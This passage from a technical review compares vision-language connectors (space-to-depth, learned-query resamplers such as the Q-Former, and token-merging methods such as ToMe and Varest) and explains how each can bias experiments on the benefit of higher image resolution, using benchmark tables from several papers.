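To raise the resolution, the software resizes each image to several scales, such as 448, 896 and 1,344 px, and cuts each version into 448 px tiles. The encoder processes the tiles separately. The software then stitches each scale's features back together, resizes them to a common grid and concatenates them at each position. With three scales and 1,152 values per feature, each position has 3,456 values before space-to-depth. Space-to-depth then merges a 2 × 2 block of positions into one vector of 13,824 values, or a 3 × 3 block into one of 31,104.

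| Version | Tokens per tile | Tiles | DocVQA | TextVQA | Average of ten benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline, 2 × 2 | 256 | 1 | 61.3 | 67.5 | 61.2 |
| Higher resolution, 2 × 2 | 256 | up to 12 | 91.1 | 77.0 | 71.5 |
| Higher resolution, 3 × 3 | 121 | up to 12 | 82.3 | 74.1 | 67.1 |
| Higher resolution, 3 × 3, extra training stage | 121 | up to 12 | 88.8 | 76.1 | 70.8 |

The rise of nearly 30 points on DocVQA isn't a token-matched result. The baseline has 256 tokens, while the higher-resolution model has up to 3,072 with 2 × 2 blocks and up to 1,452 with 3 × 3 blocks, which is still more than five times the baseline.

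The last three rows are more useful because the image processing is the same and only the connector and its training change. Moving from 2 × 2 to 3 × 3 blocks lowered DocVQA by 8.8 points. An extra stage that trained the encoder and projector together recovered 6.5 of those points. At least part of the loss was therefore due to too little training, though someone who stopped at the third row would have attributed it to the operator.

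The 6.5-point recovery may be overstated, though, because it could include a general benefit from training the encoder for longer. NVILA's table has no 2 × 2 model with the same extra stage, and such a model might also have improved.

*NVILA* also tested two learned compressors at 121 tokens per tile, with the same extra stage. TokenLearner scored 86.5 on DocVQA and a resampler scored 71.8, compared with 88.8 for space-to-depth. The paper attributes the lower scores to optimisation difficulty rather than a lack of capacity. This is plausible, since both methods must learn which parts of the image belong in each token, while space-to-depth fixes this in advance. However, the experiment doesn't test this explanation directly, and a longer training run might change the ranking.

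### LaCo's shortcut inside the encoder

*LaCo* (Liu, Niu and colleagues, 2025) moves space-to-depth into the encoder to save computation. After a chosen layer, the model stacks neighbouring features, and a two-layer network maps them back to the encoder's usual width. The remaining layers then process only a quarter as many features. A parallel path with no weights averages groups of the stacked channels to reach the same width and adds the result to the network's output.

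The paper doesn't specify which channels the shortcut averages. If it averages the r² values of each original channel, one from each patch, the shortcut is exactly average pooling. If it instead averages neighbouring values in a vector stacked patch by patch, it mixes unrelated channels from a single patch.

The idea came from *Deep Compression Autoencoder for Efficient High-Resolution Diffusion Models (2024)*, a paper on compressing images for image generators. The paper found that adding learned compression stages worked worse than rearranging space into channels. It suggested that good solutions existed for the larger networks but that training failed to reach them, so it added shortcuts that let the learned layers start from the rearrangement and learn corrections to it.

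LaCo's results seem to reflect a similar training problem. In tests with a 500-million-parameter language model and the operator placed a quarter of the way through the AIMv2 encoder, plain space-to-depth averaged 36.4 over ten benchmarks and LaCo averaged 53.1. On ChartQA, the scores were 13.7 and 55.9. Liu and colleagues attribute the difference to information that the plain operator loses.

Other results suggest that training failed. Two quite different connectors in the same position also averaged about 36 and scored about 14 on ChartQA. LaCo scored just 13.0 on ChartQA when Liu and colleagues placed it after a complete SigLIP encoder, where it should lose least. Space-to-depth after a SigLIP encoder can clearly work, because the 500-million-parameter SmolVLM also uses it and scores 62.8 with a smaller language model. Fang and colleagues lost only 0.8 points on average with plain space-to-depth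 after the sixth encoder layer. The training recipes differ across these comparisons, but a score that barely changes with the connector suggests that the model has not learned to use the image.

When training succeeded, early compression still lowered scores. With AIMv2, moving LaCo from the end of the encoder to a quarter of the way through roughly halved the encoding time but lowered the average score from 56.0 to 53.1. DocVQA fell from 73.5 to 63.8, while ScienceQA fell only from 70.7 to 69.2. Position mattered even more for Fang and colleagues' best compressor, which averaged 70.7 when placed after the sixth layer and 39.7 after the third.

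Compressing inside the encoder would also reduce the extra encoder compute that a larger image receives. With a 2 × 2 reduction a quarter of the way through, only the first quarter of the layers process the extra features. Averaged over all layers, a 448 px image then has 1.75 times as many features as a 224 px image, instead of four times as many. But only the large image would go through the modified encoder. Given the loss of almost 10 points on DocVQA, the comparison would probably understate the benefit of resolution for documents.

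### Extra capacity and undertrained projectors

The wider connector can bias the estimated effect of resolution in either direction. Its extra capacity may inflate the gain from higher resolution, and training it too little may hide that gain.

To check whether extra connector capacity contributes to the gain, an experimenter can enlarge the connector used with the small image. With the same C and D as before, a two-layer connector with 2,048 hidden units has 6.6 million weights at r = 1, 13.6 million at r = 2 and 41.9 million at r = 4. Widening the hidden layer at r = 1 to about 4,260 units matches the weight count at r = 2, and widening it to about 13,100 matches the count at r = 4. If the wider connector raises the 224 px score by two points, up to two points of the original gain may have come from capacity. The control is imperfect because the added weights still process one feature at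 a time.

An upsampled control avoids the mismatch because its connector is the same size for sharp and blurred images. However, a larger connector may be better at using the sharp detail.

Undertraining needs a different check because it can affect the sharp image more than the blurred one. The formula for unequal blocks suggests why. For K features of length 1 with an average cosine similarity of c, the mean part of the input is stronger per dimension than the part that describes differences within the window, by a factor of

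$$\frac{1+(K-1)c}{1-c}$$

At c = 0.4, this ratio is 3.7 for a 2 × 2 window and 11.7 for a 4 × 4 window. In a linear layer trained by plain gradient descent, weights on stronger inputs converge proportionally faster. The layer would therefore learn to use the mean much earlier than the arrangement within the window, and the delay would be longest for the 896 px image. Developers normally use optimisers that adjust the step size for each weight, which probably reduces the delay without removing it.

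The simplest way to check whether training ran long enough is to save checkpoints along the way and plot the difference between the high- and low-resolution scores. If the gap is still widening at the end, the run was too short to measure it. Adding a training stage like NVILA's is another option, as long as both resolutions get it.

A more informative test starts from a trained average-pooling model. Its projection V is copied into every block of the space-to-depth projection as V/K, so that both models initially produce the same tokens, and both are then trained for the same number of further steps. Any advantage the space-to-depth model gains must come from its freedom to treat the positions differently. If it falls behind on the validation data, the added weights are causing problems in training, and finding no gain from higher resolution in the same set-up is not good evidence that finer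 detail has no value.

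## Fixed-query resamplers

A resampler is a cross-attention module with a fixed number of learned queries. Each query draws on the whole encoder grid and produces one visual token, so 64 queries give 64 tokens whether the image is 224 or 896 px wide. The same set of weights handles every image size, which avoids the growing connector that complicates space-to-depth. However, a token no longer represents a fixed part of the image. The module has to learn which patches belong in each token, and if it hasn't learned this by the end of training, a larger image can appear to have no benefit.

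### Cross-attention with learned queries

Suppose the encoder produces N feature vectors and the resampler has m learned query vectors. A single attention head works in four steps.

1. Two learned matrices turn each feature into a key k and a value v.
2. The head takes the dot product of each query q with each key and divides it by √d, where d is the number of entries in a key. The result is a score called a logit, s.
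3. A softmax turns the N logits of each query into positive weights that sum to 1.
4. Each token is the sum of all the values, multiplied by that query's weights.

$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}}, \qquad a_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{l=1}^{N} e^{s_{il}}}, \qquad t_i = \sum_{j=1}^{N} a_{ij}\,v_j$$

Each query produces one output token, so a resampler with m queries outputs m tokens for any number of input tokens N, without a reduction ratio to choose. A 518 px image with 14 px patches has a 37 × 37 grid, which no square window between 1 × 1 and 37 × 37 divides evenly, but a resampler can process it like any other grid.

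The formula does not favour neighbouring patches. Shuffling the N features leaves every token unchanged, so location information must come from the features themselves or from position codes added to them.

### The Perceiver Resampler and the Q-Former

*Flamingo* (2022), which describes a DeepMind model, introduced the Perceiver Resampler to vision-language models. The resampler has 64 queries and six layers. Each layer passes its outputs to the next as new queries, so later layers can refine what earlier ones selected. The keys and values come from both the image features and the queries, which worked slightly better than the features alone. In an ablation on the 3-billion-parameter model, the resampler averaged 70.7 over five benchmarks, with scores measured relative to the best published results. A plain multilayer network averaged 66.6 and an ordinary transformer 66.7.

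The Q-Former, from *BLIP-2* (2023), has 32 queries and 188 million parameters, most of which are initialized from the language model BERT. Its queries exchange information with one another and, during pre-training, with the text of a caption. The first stage trains the Q-Former for 250,000 steps to match images with captions and to generate the captions. The second stage connects it to a frozen language model and trains it for another 80,000 steps. Skipping the first stage substantially lowered scores on visual question answering.

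This pre-training trains the queries to extract what captions describe. The caption of a photographed receipt may well identify it as a receipt but is unlikely to list the prices.

### What changes when the encoder grid grows

A larger grid gives each query more keys to divide its weight among. If one patch has a logit 5 higher than all the others, and the others are equal, its weight is

$$a = \frac{e^5}{e^5 + N - 1}$$

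This weight is 0.37 among 256 keys and 0.13 among 1,024. But an object that covers one patch at 224 px covers four at 448 px. If all four have the same advantage, their combined weight is still 0.37.

| Image | Keys | Detail one patch wide | Object that covered one patch at 224 px |
|---|---|---|---|
| 224 px | 256 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| 448 px | 1,024 | 0.13 | 0.37 |
| 896 px | 4,096 | 0.03 | 0.37 |

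The diluted details are therefore those one patch wide at 448 px. They would have filled only a quarter of a patch at 224 px, so they are what the higher resolution was supposed to add.

Training can compensate through longer queries or keys, which would be enough to raise the advantage from 5 to about 6.4 and restore a weight of 0.37 among 1,024 keys. A model trained at 448 px can learn this, but a model given larger images only after training cannot. Real logits also vary from patch to patch, and a resampler with many heads can devote one to small details, so the table shows the direction of the effect better than its size.

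Position codes must also cover the larger grid. With one learned code per key on a 16 × 16 grid, moving to a 32 × 32 grid leaves four times as many positions as codes. Designers usually interpolate between the old codes, which makes neighbouring codes about half as different as before. A query that relied on the codes to select one patch will then tend to select several adjacent ones. These cover roughly the same part of the scene as the old patch, so coarse selection still works, but separating a small detail from its neighbours becomes harder. Flamingo's resampler omits spatial codes. They brought no improvement, probably because its convolutional encoder already records location in the features.

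### Tokens without a fixed place

With 2 × 2 pooling, the fortieth token represents the same block of every image, whereas a resampler's fortieth token might draw mainly on a face in one photograph and on the sky in the next. The area a resampler token draws on is learned, depends on the image, and can overlap with the areas other tokens draw on. Some patches may contribute almost nothing to any token.

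*Slot-VLM* (2024) shows the attention weights of BLIP-2's 32 queries on two images. The same query covered different regions in different heads, and within one head a few queries usually took in most of the information. The queries had no obvious separate roles.

In *Lost in Space*, Pantazopoulos, Suglia and colleagues (2024) tested what location information such tokens contain by training a linear layer to find a described object from the Q-Former's output. The layer did better on categories with large objects and worse on categories whose objects tend to lie far from the centre of the image. The tokens seem to be worst at representing small objects near the edge, which are typical targets in resolution experiments.

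Moving footprints also complicate the upsampled control. Pooling uses the same windows for the sharp and blurred copies of an image, but a resampler's queries may weight the two copies differently. Blurring a price tag removes the digits and may also shift the queries' weight to something else, so the difference in score may reflect both changes.

### Idefics2 and the limit of 64 tokens

In *What matters when building vision-language models?*, Laurençon, Tronchon and colleagues (2024) varied the number of queries while developing Idefics2, an 8-billion-parameter model from Hugging Face. They trained each version for 6,000 steps and averaged its scores on general questions, TextVQA, OKVQA and captioning. The average was 71.7 with 64 queries and 71.2 with 128. They found no gain beyond 64 tokens, but they note that other groups had found the opposite and that longer training on more data might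 change the result.

The average could easily hide a benefit for reading text, because TextVQA is the only one of the four benchmarks that tests it. A gain of 2 points on TextVQA would raise the average by half a point.

In another of their ablations, adding the resampler cut the sequence from 729 tokens to 64 and raised the average from 51.8 to 60.3. The resampler's extra trainable layers are a more likely cause of the improvement than the shorter sequence, because the encoder and language model were frozen and the version without a resampler had only a projection layer to train.

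Idefics2 also provides a token-matched test of resolution. The model can split an image into four crops and add a view of the whole image, using 64 tokens for each view, or 320 in total. Raising the resolution of all five views to the maximum left the token count unchanged and moved TextVQA from 73.0 to 73.6 and DocVQA from 72.9 to 72.7. The scores may have barely changed because the original images contained no more detail or because the resampler did not pass it on, so the result does not establish that extra resolution has almost no value once an image has been split.

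The developers replaced the resampler with space-to-depth in the next version, Idefics3, because 64 tokens per image had become a bottleneck for reading text, according to *Building and better understanding vision-language models* (2024). One Idefics2 token could represent about 15,000 pixels (a 980 px square divided by 64), while an Idefics3 token represents 784. The switch changed both the operator and the token density, so it doesn't show that the resampler itself caused the bottleneck.

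### Lost locality in Honeybee and DeCo

*Honeybee* (Cha, Kang and colleagues, 2023) argues that resamplers lose local context. In its example, the attention map concentrates on a man and largely misses the meals, cups and people around him. The paper proposes the C-Abstractor, which puts convolutions before and after average pooling. It compares the C-Abstractor with a resampler on six spatial tasks, such as judging where an object is.

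*DeCo* (Yao, Li and colleagues, 2024) similarly compares a Q-Former with adaptive average pooling, which calculates its window size from the desired number of tokens. It uses LLaVA-1.5's training data and reduces 576 features to 144 tokens.

| Study | Connector | Features | Tokens | Average on spatial tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cha and colleagues | resampler | 256 | 144 | 43.9 |
| Cha and colleagues | C-Abstractor | 256 | 144 | 53.5 |
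| Cha and colleagues | resampler | 256 | 256 | 45.6 |
| Cha and colleagues | linear | 256 | 256 | 52.6 |
| Yao and colleagues | Q-Former | 576 | 144 | 40.9 |
| Yao and colleagues | C-Abstractor | 576 | 144 | 54.4 |
| Yao and colleagues | adaptive average pooling | 576 | 144 | 56.0 |
| Yao and colleagues | linear | 576 | 576 | 56.4 |

The third row is the most informative because the resampler has 256 queries for 256 features, so it doesn't reduce the number of tokens. It still scores 7.0 points below a linear layer, which a shortage of tokens can't explain. The resampler either mixed the features in a way that obscured location or hadn't learned to keep them apart.

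In DeCo, the Q-Former also scored lower than pooling on TextVQA (50.7 against 56.2) and much lower on RefCOCO (15.1 against 43.4), where the model must give the coordinates of a described object. It did slightly better on VizWiz, a set of questions that blind people asked about their own photographs.

To find out what the Q-Former loses, Yao and colleagues combined attention weights with gradients to make relevance maps. One map traces a description back to the visual tokens, another traces each token back to the image patches, and multiplying them links the description to the patches. For a picture of several remote controls, the description mentioned purple and red buttons. With a linear connector or pooling, the map highlighted the right remote. With the Q-Former, which had 64 tokens in this example, several tokens drew on nearly the same patches and the coloured buttons had disappeared.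 A few pictures can't establish how often this happens, but repeated tokens would help explain the low scores.

### How much of the gap is undertraining

Both studies gave the resampler little training. Cha and colleagues ran their comparison with a quarter of the pre-training steps they used for their final models. Yao and colleagues used 558,000 image-text pairs for pre-training and 665,000 examples for instruction tuning, and their Q-Former had only two layers, taken from BLIP-2. They report that Qwen-VL needed 1.4 billion pre-training examples for its resampler. They concede that pooling has an advantage only when training is limited, and cite MM1's finding that the type of connector matters little when resources are ample.

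*xGen-MM (BLIP-3)* (2024), on a model family from Salesforce, gives this reply some support. Both connectors went through the main pre-training stage. One was a resampler with 128 queries for 729 features, and the other was a small network with 2 × 2 max pooling, which keeps the largest value in each window. The resampler produced fewer tokens but scored higher on general questions (63.1 against 61.7) and on science and mathematics (43.4 against 41.8). It scored lower on reading text (70.4 against 72.2), but this deficit is far smaller than in DeCo, and part of it may come from having fewer tokens.

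Pantazopoulos and colleagues also found that a resampler can represent location if it is trained to. Their linear layer scored 30.3 at finding described objects when the Q-Former was frozen, and 71.7 when they trained the two together. Larger probes on the frozen module barely helped. But this Q-Former receives the description as well as the image, so it had to preserve the location of only one object at a time. A resampler that receives only the image has to preserve the location of every object that someone might ask about, so it would probably score below 71.7.

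Text remains the hardest case for the training explanation. *NVLM* (2024), from NVIDIA, describes trying to make a Flamingo model memorise 30,000 document-reading examples. The training loss stayed around 0.4 after many epochs with the resampler, but had fallen to 0 by the same point without it. The paper's hypothesis is that cross-attention shuffles the spatial information in a way that later layers can't easily undo. *NVILA*'s resampler, which trailed space-to-depth by 17 points on DocVQA at an equal token count, fits the same pattern.

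Limited training probably explains much of the gap on general and spatial questions. The resampler trailed at reading text in all of these comparisons, and only the xGen-MM result suggests that enough training nearly closes that gap.

### Attention pooling inside small windows

If each query attends only to a small window, the attention weights are still learned, but each output token again has a fixed location. *Molmo and PixMo* (Deitke, Clark and colleagues, 2024) does this with 2 × 2 windows. The mean of the four patch features is the query, the four features supply the keys and values, and the output is one token. If the attention weights are equal, the result is average pooling followed by a linear layer. If one patch has a much higher logit than the others, the token mostly represents that patch.

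Dilution is far weaker here because each window has few keys. The same logit advantage of 5 gives a patch a weight of 0.98 in a 2 × 2 window and 0.91 in a 4 × 4 window. The token also covers the same block in sharp and blurred images, so the upsampled control works as it does with pooling.

In Molmo, attention pooling averaged 76.9 over 11 benchmarks, compared with 76.1 for stacking the four features as space-to-depth does. The result is a little surprising because attention pooling, like averaging, discards the arrangement within a window, while stacking preserves it. The stacked vectors may have been harder to learn from, but a 0.8-point difference is weak evidence for that.

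The design is still in use. *Molmo2* (2026) describes 2 × 2 windows for images and 3 × 3 windows for video frames, with the same connector weights for both. Sharing weights is useful for token-matched controls because images of 224, 448 and 896 px could all pass through the same connector, with only the window size changing. At 224 px, each window would hold a single patch, whose attention weight is always 1, so the module would act as an ordinary projection. Larger windows would still blend features from more patches.

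### When a resampler hides the benefit of resolution

At the start of training, a resampler's logits are usually close to equal, so each of the N weights is close to 1/N and every token is roughly the mean of the whole image. That mean changes little when the image becomes sharper, so a barely trained resampler would give nearly the same tokens at 224 and 448 px, and detail would appear to have no value on the benchmarks. An upsampled control wouldn't reveal the problem, because the sharp and blurred copies pass through the same resampler and would score alike.

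Liu, You and colleagues (2024), in *InfiMM-HD*, trained a Flamingo-style model at two resolutions, with and without a Perceiver Resampler:

| Image | Resampler | DocVQA | TextVQA | GQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 224 px | no | 25.6 | 50.0 | 60.7 |
| 448 px | no | 44.9 | 64.1 | 61.3 |
| 224 px | yes | 25.2 | 48.9 | 57.7 |
| 448 px | yes | 30.7 | 56.0 | 56.9 |

At 224 px, the resampler barely lowers scores on the two text benchmarks. At 448 px, it lowers DocVQA by 14.2 points and TextVQA by 8.1. Raising the resolution improves DocVQA by 19.3 points without the resampler but only 5.5 with it, and with the resampler GQA drops slightly instead of improving slightly. Testing only the version with a resampler would therefore make resolution seem much less important than it is in the version without one.

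InfiMM-HD calls the resampler an information bottleneck, but its table can't separate the effect of a poor resampler from that of a fixed token count. Without the resampler, the language model can draw on four times as many features at 448 px as at 224 px, so the 19.3-point gain isn't matched for token count. Gemma 3 gained 13.5 points on DocVQA between 256 and 448 px with average pooling and a constant 256 tokens, which suggests that a fixed count alone needn't limit the gain to the resampler's 5.5 points. However, the two models differ in many other ways, possibly including the number of tokens. Training may also explain the resampler's smaller gain. InfiMM-HD's main recipe has 120,000 steps of pre-training at 224 px, but only 8,000 in the first stage at 448 px, with much smaller batches. If the resampler followed this schedule, it had little time to adjust to the larger grid.

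The comparison lacks a grid operator with the same token count as the resampler. To add one, an experimenter would train two models at 224 px and two at 448 px. At each resolution, one model would use a 256-query resampler and the other would use attention pooling, with one-patch windows at 224 px and 2 × 2-patch windows at 448 px. All four models produce 256 tokens. If the larger image helps with windowed pooling but not with the resampler, the added detail is useful and the resampler is masking its benefit.

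Training all four models for longer then tests whether undertraining is the reason. If the resampler's gain from resolution levels off well below the other gain, the pre-training objective or the module's design is a more likely cause than undertraining.

NVLM's memorisation test takes less compute and can be done before the full runs. The experimenter trains each 448 px model on a small set of text images until the loss stops falling. If the loss stays high with the resampler but reaches zero with windowed pooling, a result from that resampler showing no effect of resolution deserves little trust. Passing the test is weaker evidence than failing it, because a model can memorise a page's text by recognising its layout, without reading any letters.

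## Token merging

Token merging averages similar features until the target number of tokens remains. It has no window size to choose and usually no weights to train, so it can reduce an image of almost any resolution to exactly 256 tokens. But the number of tokens each part of the image gets depends on its content, so a comparison that uses merging holds the total fixed while the number of tokens on a face, a patch of sky or a line of print changes.

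### How ToMe chooses what to merge

The best-known method is ToMe, which Bolya, Fu and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Token Merging*. It works inside a vision transformer, between the attention step and the feed-forward network of each layer:

1. Assign the tokens alternately to two sets, A and B.
2. Link each token in A to its most similar token in B. Similarity is the cosine between the tokens' attention keys.
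3. Keep the r strongest links and drop the rest.
4. Merge the tokens that are still linked. Each counts in proportion to its size s, the number of patches it already represents.
5. Join the two sets again, which leaves r fewer tokens.

For a token a in A and its partner b in B, the merged token is

$$y = \frac{s_a x_a + s_b x_b}{s_a + s_b}$$

A token that already represents three patches of wall counts three times as much as a single patch that joins it. When several tokens in A share one partner, they all merge together.

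Merging also affects attention. Twenty-five identical patches of sky have 25 keys, but the token that replaces them has only one. ToMe corrects for this by adding the logarithm of each token's size:

$$\text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d}} + \log s\right)$$

Adding log 25 to a logit multiplies its exponential by 25, so the merged token gets as much weight as the 25 patches would have together. *ToSA* (2025), a spatially aware variant, uses the same correction. The language model normally has no such term, so a merged sky gets a smaller share of its attention than an unmerged one.

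Small choices in the merging algorithm affect accuracy. Bolya and colleagues applied token merging, without retraining, to an encoder that classifies ImageNet photographs, removing 98% of the tokens by the last layer. Accuracy fell from 85.96% to 84.25%. It was 83.57% with unweighted averages and 81.07% with the sequence split into first and second halves instead of alternately.

The split into two sets also rules out some good merges. *Accelerating Transformers with Spectrum-Preserving Token Merging* (2024) points out that if a whole group of similar tokens lands in A, its members can only merge with tokens unlike them. On a grid with an even number of columns, alternate assignment puts all the patches in a column in the same set, so in the first layer a patch can't merge with the one directly above or below it, however similar they are.

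### From 1,024 patches to 256 tokens

A 448 px image with 14 px patches gives 1,024 tokens. In an encoder with 24 layers, merging r = 32 tokens per layer removes 24 × 32 = 768 and leaves 256, the same number as an unmerged 224 px image. ToMe also has a decreasing schedule, which removes 2r tokens in the first layer and none in the last, so it reaches the same count but does more of the merging in early layers. A third option is to run the encoder without merging and then merge its output tokens.

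| Image and merging schedule | Features entering a layer, on average | Relative to 224 px | Final tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 224 px, no merging | 256 | 1 | 256 |
| 448 px, 32 per layer | 656 | 2.6 | 256 |
| 448 px, 64 falling to 0 | about 520 | 2.0 | 256 |
| 448 px, after the encoder | 1,024 | 4.0 | 256 |

Merging tokens inside the encoder narrows the difference in compute between the two resolutions, but it also changes the features, because later layers attend to averages instead of patches. Merging after the encoder only averages its output features before they reach the language model. That makes the result easier to interpret, but the encoder still processes four times as many patches for the larger image.

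The merging schedule can affect scores even when the final token count is the same. Bolya and colleagues trained an encoder with r = 8 and got 85.1% on ImageNet with the constant schedule and 84.2% with the decreasing one. A resolution study that reports only "256 tokens after merging" therefore omits a choice that can change accuracy by almost a percentage point.

### More tokens for the busy parts

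Suppose sky and sand fill 800 of the 1,024 patches in a beach photograph, and a group of people fills the other 224. If merging reduces the sky and sand to 32 tokens and leaves the 224 tokens for the people unmerged, the image has 256 tokens in total.

| Condition | Sky and sand | People | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 224 px, no reduction | 200 | 56 | 256 |
| 448 px, 2 × 2 average pooling | 200 | 56 | 256 |
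| 448 px, merging | 32 | 224 | 256 |
| 448 px, no reduction | 800 | 224 | 1,024 |

With merging, the people get four times as many tokens as at 224 px, the same number as in the unmatched ablation. For a question about the people, this control hardly controls token count. A gain could come from finer detail or from having more tokens to hold it, as in *ResVision*'s counting test, where the model failed once objects had to share tokens. Real images are rarely this extreme, but Bolya and colleagues show an image of a monkey holding an orange in which the orange keeps its own token, even though it covers only one patch, while large uniform areas share theirs.

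A full page of text, by contrast, has little plain area to collapse, so merging has to combine letters. Fu and colleagues' Varest keeps detected text patches separate, but it has to merge them too when they outnumber the available tokens. Removing the text detector from the LLaVA-1.5-7B version lowered scores by up to 1.4 points on TextVQA, which mostly shows text within photographs, and by up to 0.8 on DocVQA, which shows pages of text. Merging may therefore exaggerate the benefit of resolution on sparse photographs and understate it on dense documents.

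Blurring can change the footprints in an upsampled control, as it can with a resampler. It makes neighbouring patches more alike, so a blurred price tag may merge into the shelf behind it while the sharp one keeps several tokens. One remedy is to record which patches merge together in the sharp image and merge the same patches in the blurred copy.

### Lost order and position

Unlike pooling, ToMe doesn't preserve token order, because it rearranges the sequence when it joins sets A and B after each layer. It can also merge patches that aren't adjacent. In a picture with several Boston terriers, it merged the same body parts across different dogs. A token that averages two dogs' ears has no single correct location, and the midpoint between the ears may not be on either dog. This matters little for identifying the breed, but a good deal for counting the dogs or telling which is on the left.

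Varest restores some of this information with a position tag, a small learned vector computed from the centre and size of each merged region. When Fu and colleagues retrained LLaVA-1.5-7B without the tag, its average score on locating described objects fell by 3.2 points at their 32-token budget and 2.5 at 64, while its average over all benchmarks was essentially unchanged at 224 tokens. In a resolution experiment, both images should have the tag, because otherwise only the larger one includes this location information.

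### Why pruning is a weaker match

Pruning also reduces 1,024 features to 256, but by deleting 768 of them. The remaining patches cover only a quarter of the image in fine detail, whereas the 256 patches of a 224 px image cover all of it coarsely. Attention in the encoder has already mixed some of the deleted patches' content into other patches, but whole regions can still be left without a token of their own.

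In ToMe's ImageNet ablation, random pruning reached 79.22% accuracy and attention-based pruning 79.48%, both about five points below merging. The ranking is less consistent in vision-language models. *PACT* (Dhouib, Vanier and colleagues, 2025) compared how many visual tokens each method could remove from LLaVA-OneVision-7B while keeping 98.6% of the model's original score. ToMe removed 40%, the pruning method FastV 50%, and the PACT method, which combines pruning with merging, 71.3%. In Fu and colleagues' tests on LLaVA-1.5-7B, FastV was ahead of ToMe at a budget of 224 tokens (86.2% of original performance against 78.5%) but far behind at 64 (42.4% against 72.0%). DivPrune, which keeps a diverse set of tokens, beat ToMe by about 2 points at every budget.

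Pruning is therefore a weak control even when it scores well, because its selection rule decides which parts of the image the model can use, and that rule may have little to do with content. Dhouib and colleagues found that ranking tokens by the average attention they receive favours those early in the sequence, normally those at the top of the image. Averaging only over the tokens able to attend to each one reversed the bias. A model could thus lose the total on a receipt because it is printed at the bottom. FastV and PACT also remove tokens only after some layers of the language model have processed them all, so they don't match the number of tokens entering the language model.

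### Varest and ToMe at equal budgets

Varest merges neighbouring cells of the token grid across the weakest object boundaries, which a small network predicts from the image. Fu and colleagues illustrate why the choice of boundary matters with a question about the colour of a jacket. The model still answered "Blue" when all the patches of two people shared one token, but answered "White" when that token also included the snowboard.

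The method was compared with ToMe on 13 benchmarks using LLaVA-1.5-7B, which normally takes 576 visual tokens. The table gives the percentage of the uncompressed model's performance that each version retained. The token budget is an average over the language model's layers.

| Budget | ToMe, untrained | Varest without its detectors | Varest, merging only | Full Varest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 224 | 78.5 | 101.4 | 101.8 | 101.9 |
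| 128 | 75.3 | 98.2 | 99.6 | 100.4 |
| 64 | 72.0 | 92.7 | 95.5 | 97.1 |
| 32 | 67.4 | 85.6 | 89.2 | 92.3 |

The full version doesn't exactly match ToMe's token count. At a budget of 224, it passes 358 tokens to the language model and keeps only 90 after the middle layer, whereas the compute that Fu and colleagues list for ToMe corresponds to 224 tokens in every layer. The "merging only" version also keeps its count constant, so it is the fairer comparison with ToMe, and it still leads by about 22 to 24 points.

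Better boundaries account for only a minor part of that lead. The version without detectors replaces the predicted boundaries with an ordering based on CLIP features and does not protect text, but Fu and colleagues retrained it the same way as the full model. It retains 101.4% at 224 tokens, only 0.5 points less than full Varest. The detectors matter more when there are fewer tokens, and at 32 tokens they account for nearly 7 of the 25 points between ToMe and full Varest.

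The rest of the gap reflects training and other differences from ToMe. Even without detectors, Varest starts by merging adjacent cells, uses position tags and merges after the encoder. No version of ToMe went through the same training, so the table can't isolate the effect of training, but other results give a rough idea of it. The trained version of VisionZip, which keeps some tokens and combines others, retained 5 to 9.5 points more than the untrained version. On ImageNet, training with ToMe in place reduced the loss from 1.7 points to 0.6. However, training doesn't make every merging rule effective. CORE, a trained method that merges whole objects, retained less than untrained ToMe at all four budgets, with its retention falling from 68.6% to 57.2%.

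Fu and colleagues argue that their training isn't responsible for the gains on LLaVA, because the same fine-tuning without compression changed the average score by only −0.2 points. That rules out a general improvement in the model, but training on merged tokens may still have taught the model to use them, which is probably the main benefit of the training. An experimenter who adds ToMe to an already trained 448 px model could therefore see a large drop in score because the merged tokens are unfamiliar, and mistake it for evidence that detail has no value.

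On Qwen3.8-27B, a much stronger model, the fine-tuning did improve performance generally, by 2.35 points without compression. With 11% of the tokens, Varest retained 91.2% of the original model's performance, or 88.5% of the fine-tuned model's. The losses were very uneven. With 5.6% of the tokens, the DocVQA score fell from 96.4 to 69.6, while the GQA score rose slightly, from 61.8 to 62.6.

### RVLM on larger images

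RVLM groups patches by colour before the encoder runs. A segmentation algorithm divides the image into connected regions, each patch joins one region, and regions of more than 16 patches split into smaller groups. Attention pooling then turns each group into one token. Khosla and colleagues trained a baseline the same way but with fixed pooling windows, and compared the two models on images of different native sizes. They averaged scores over all the examples in each size range.

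| Image size (megapixels) | Fixed windows, score | Regions, score | Fixed windows, tokens | Regions, tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.14–0.41 | 85.3 | 85.3 | 691 | 660 |
| 0.55–0.76 | 69.8 | 70.2 | 987 | 797 |
| 0.83–1.38 | 72.6 | 73.8 | 1,608 | 1,076 |
| 1.55–2.01 | 69.0 | 73.6 | 2,499 | 1,358 |
| 2.08–2.63 | 68.4 | 73.7 | 3,277 | 1,581 |

Each range contains different examples, so only the scores within a row are comparable. The region model's advantage grows from nothing to 5.3 points as images get larger, even though it uses about half as many tokens in the last row. Khosla and colleagues conclude that regions scale better with resolution than fixed pooling.

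That is true of these two trained models, but the fixed-window baseline may have failed on the largest images for another reason. Training allowed at most 14 crops of 378 px per image, and testing allowed 32. Fourteen crops cover at most 2.0 megapixels, so every image in the last row exceeds the training limit. The baseline also averaged 3,277 visual tokens on these images, more than the 3,072-token sequences used in training, while the region model averaged 1,581. The baseline scored 61.9 on counting in this range and the region model scored 87.8, but the two were nearly level on questions about images (93.2 and 92.9). An unfamiliar sequence length could explain much of the counting failure. Training the baseline with 32 crops would test this.

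The region model's encoder still processes the full patch grid, so regions save compute only in the language model. Raising the segmentation's minimum region size from 32 to 128 pixels, without retraining, reduced the average token count from 963 to 736. The InfographicVQA score fell from 74.3 to 70.7, while the score on A-OKVQA, a set of general questions about photographs, rose from 74.8 to 75.2.

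### T-REN's nearly constant token count

*T-REN* (Khosla, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2026) describes an encoder whose token count hardly changes with resolution. The encoder places a grid of points on the image and produces three candidate tokens per point, so that one can represent a wheel and another the whole car. It then averages candidates that are almost identical or cover nearly the same area. A sharper picture of the same car has the same wheels, so the count stays roughly constant even though no target count is set. But the count varies between scenes, and matching it exactly would require adjustment for each image.

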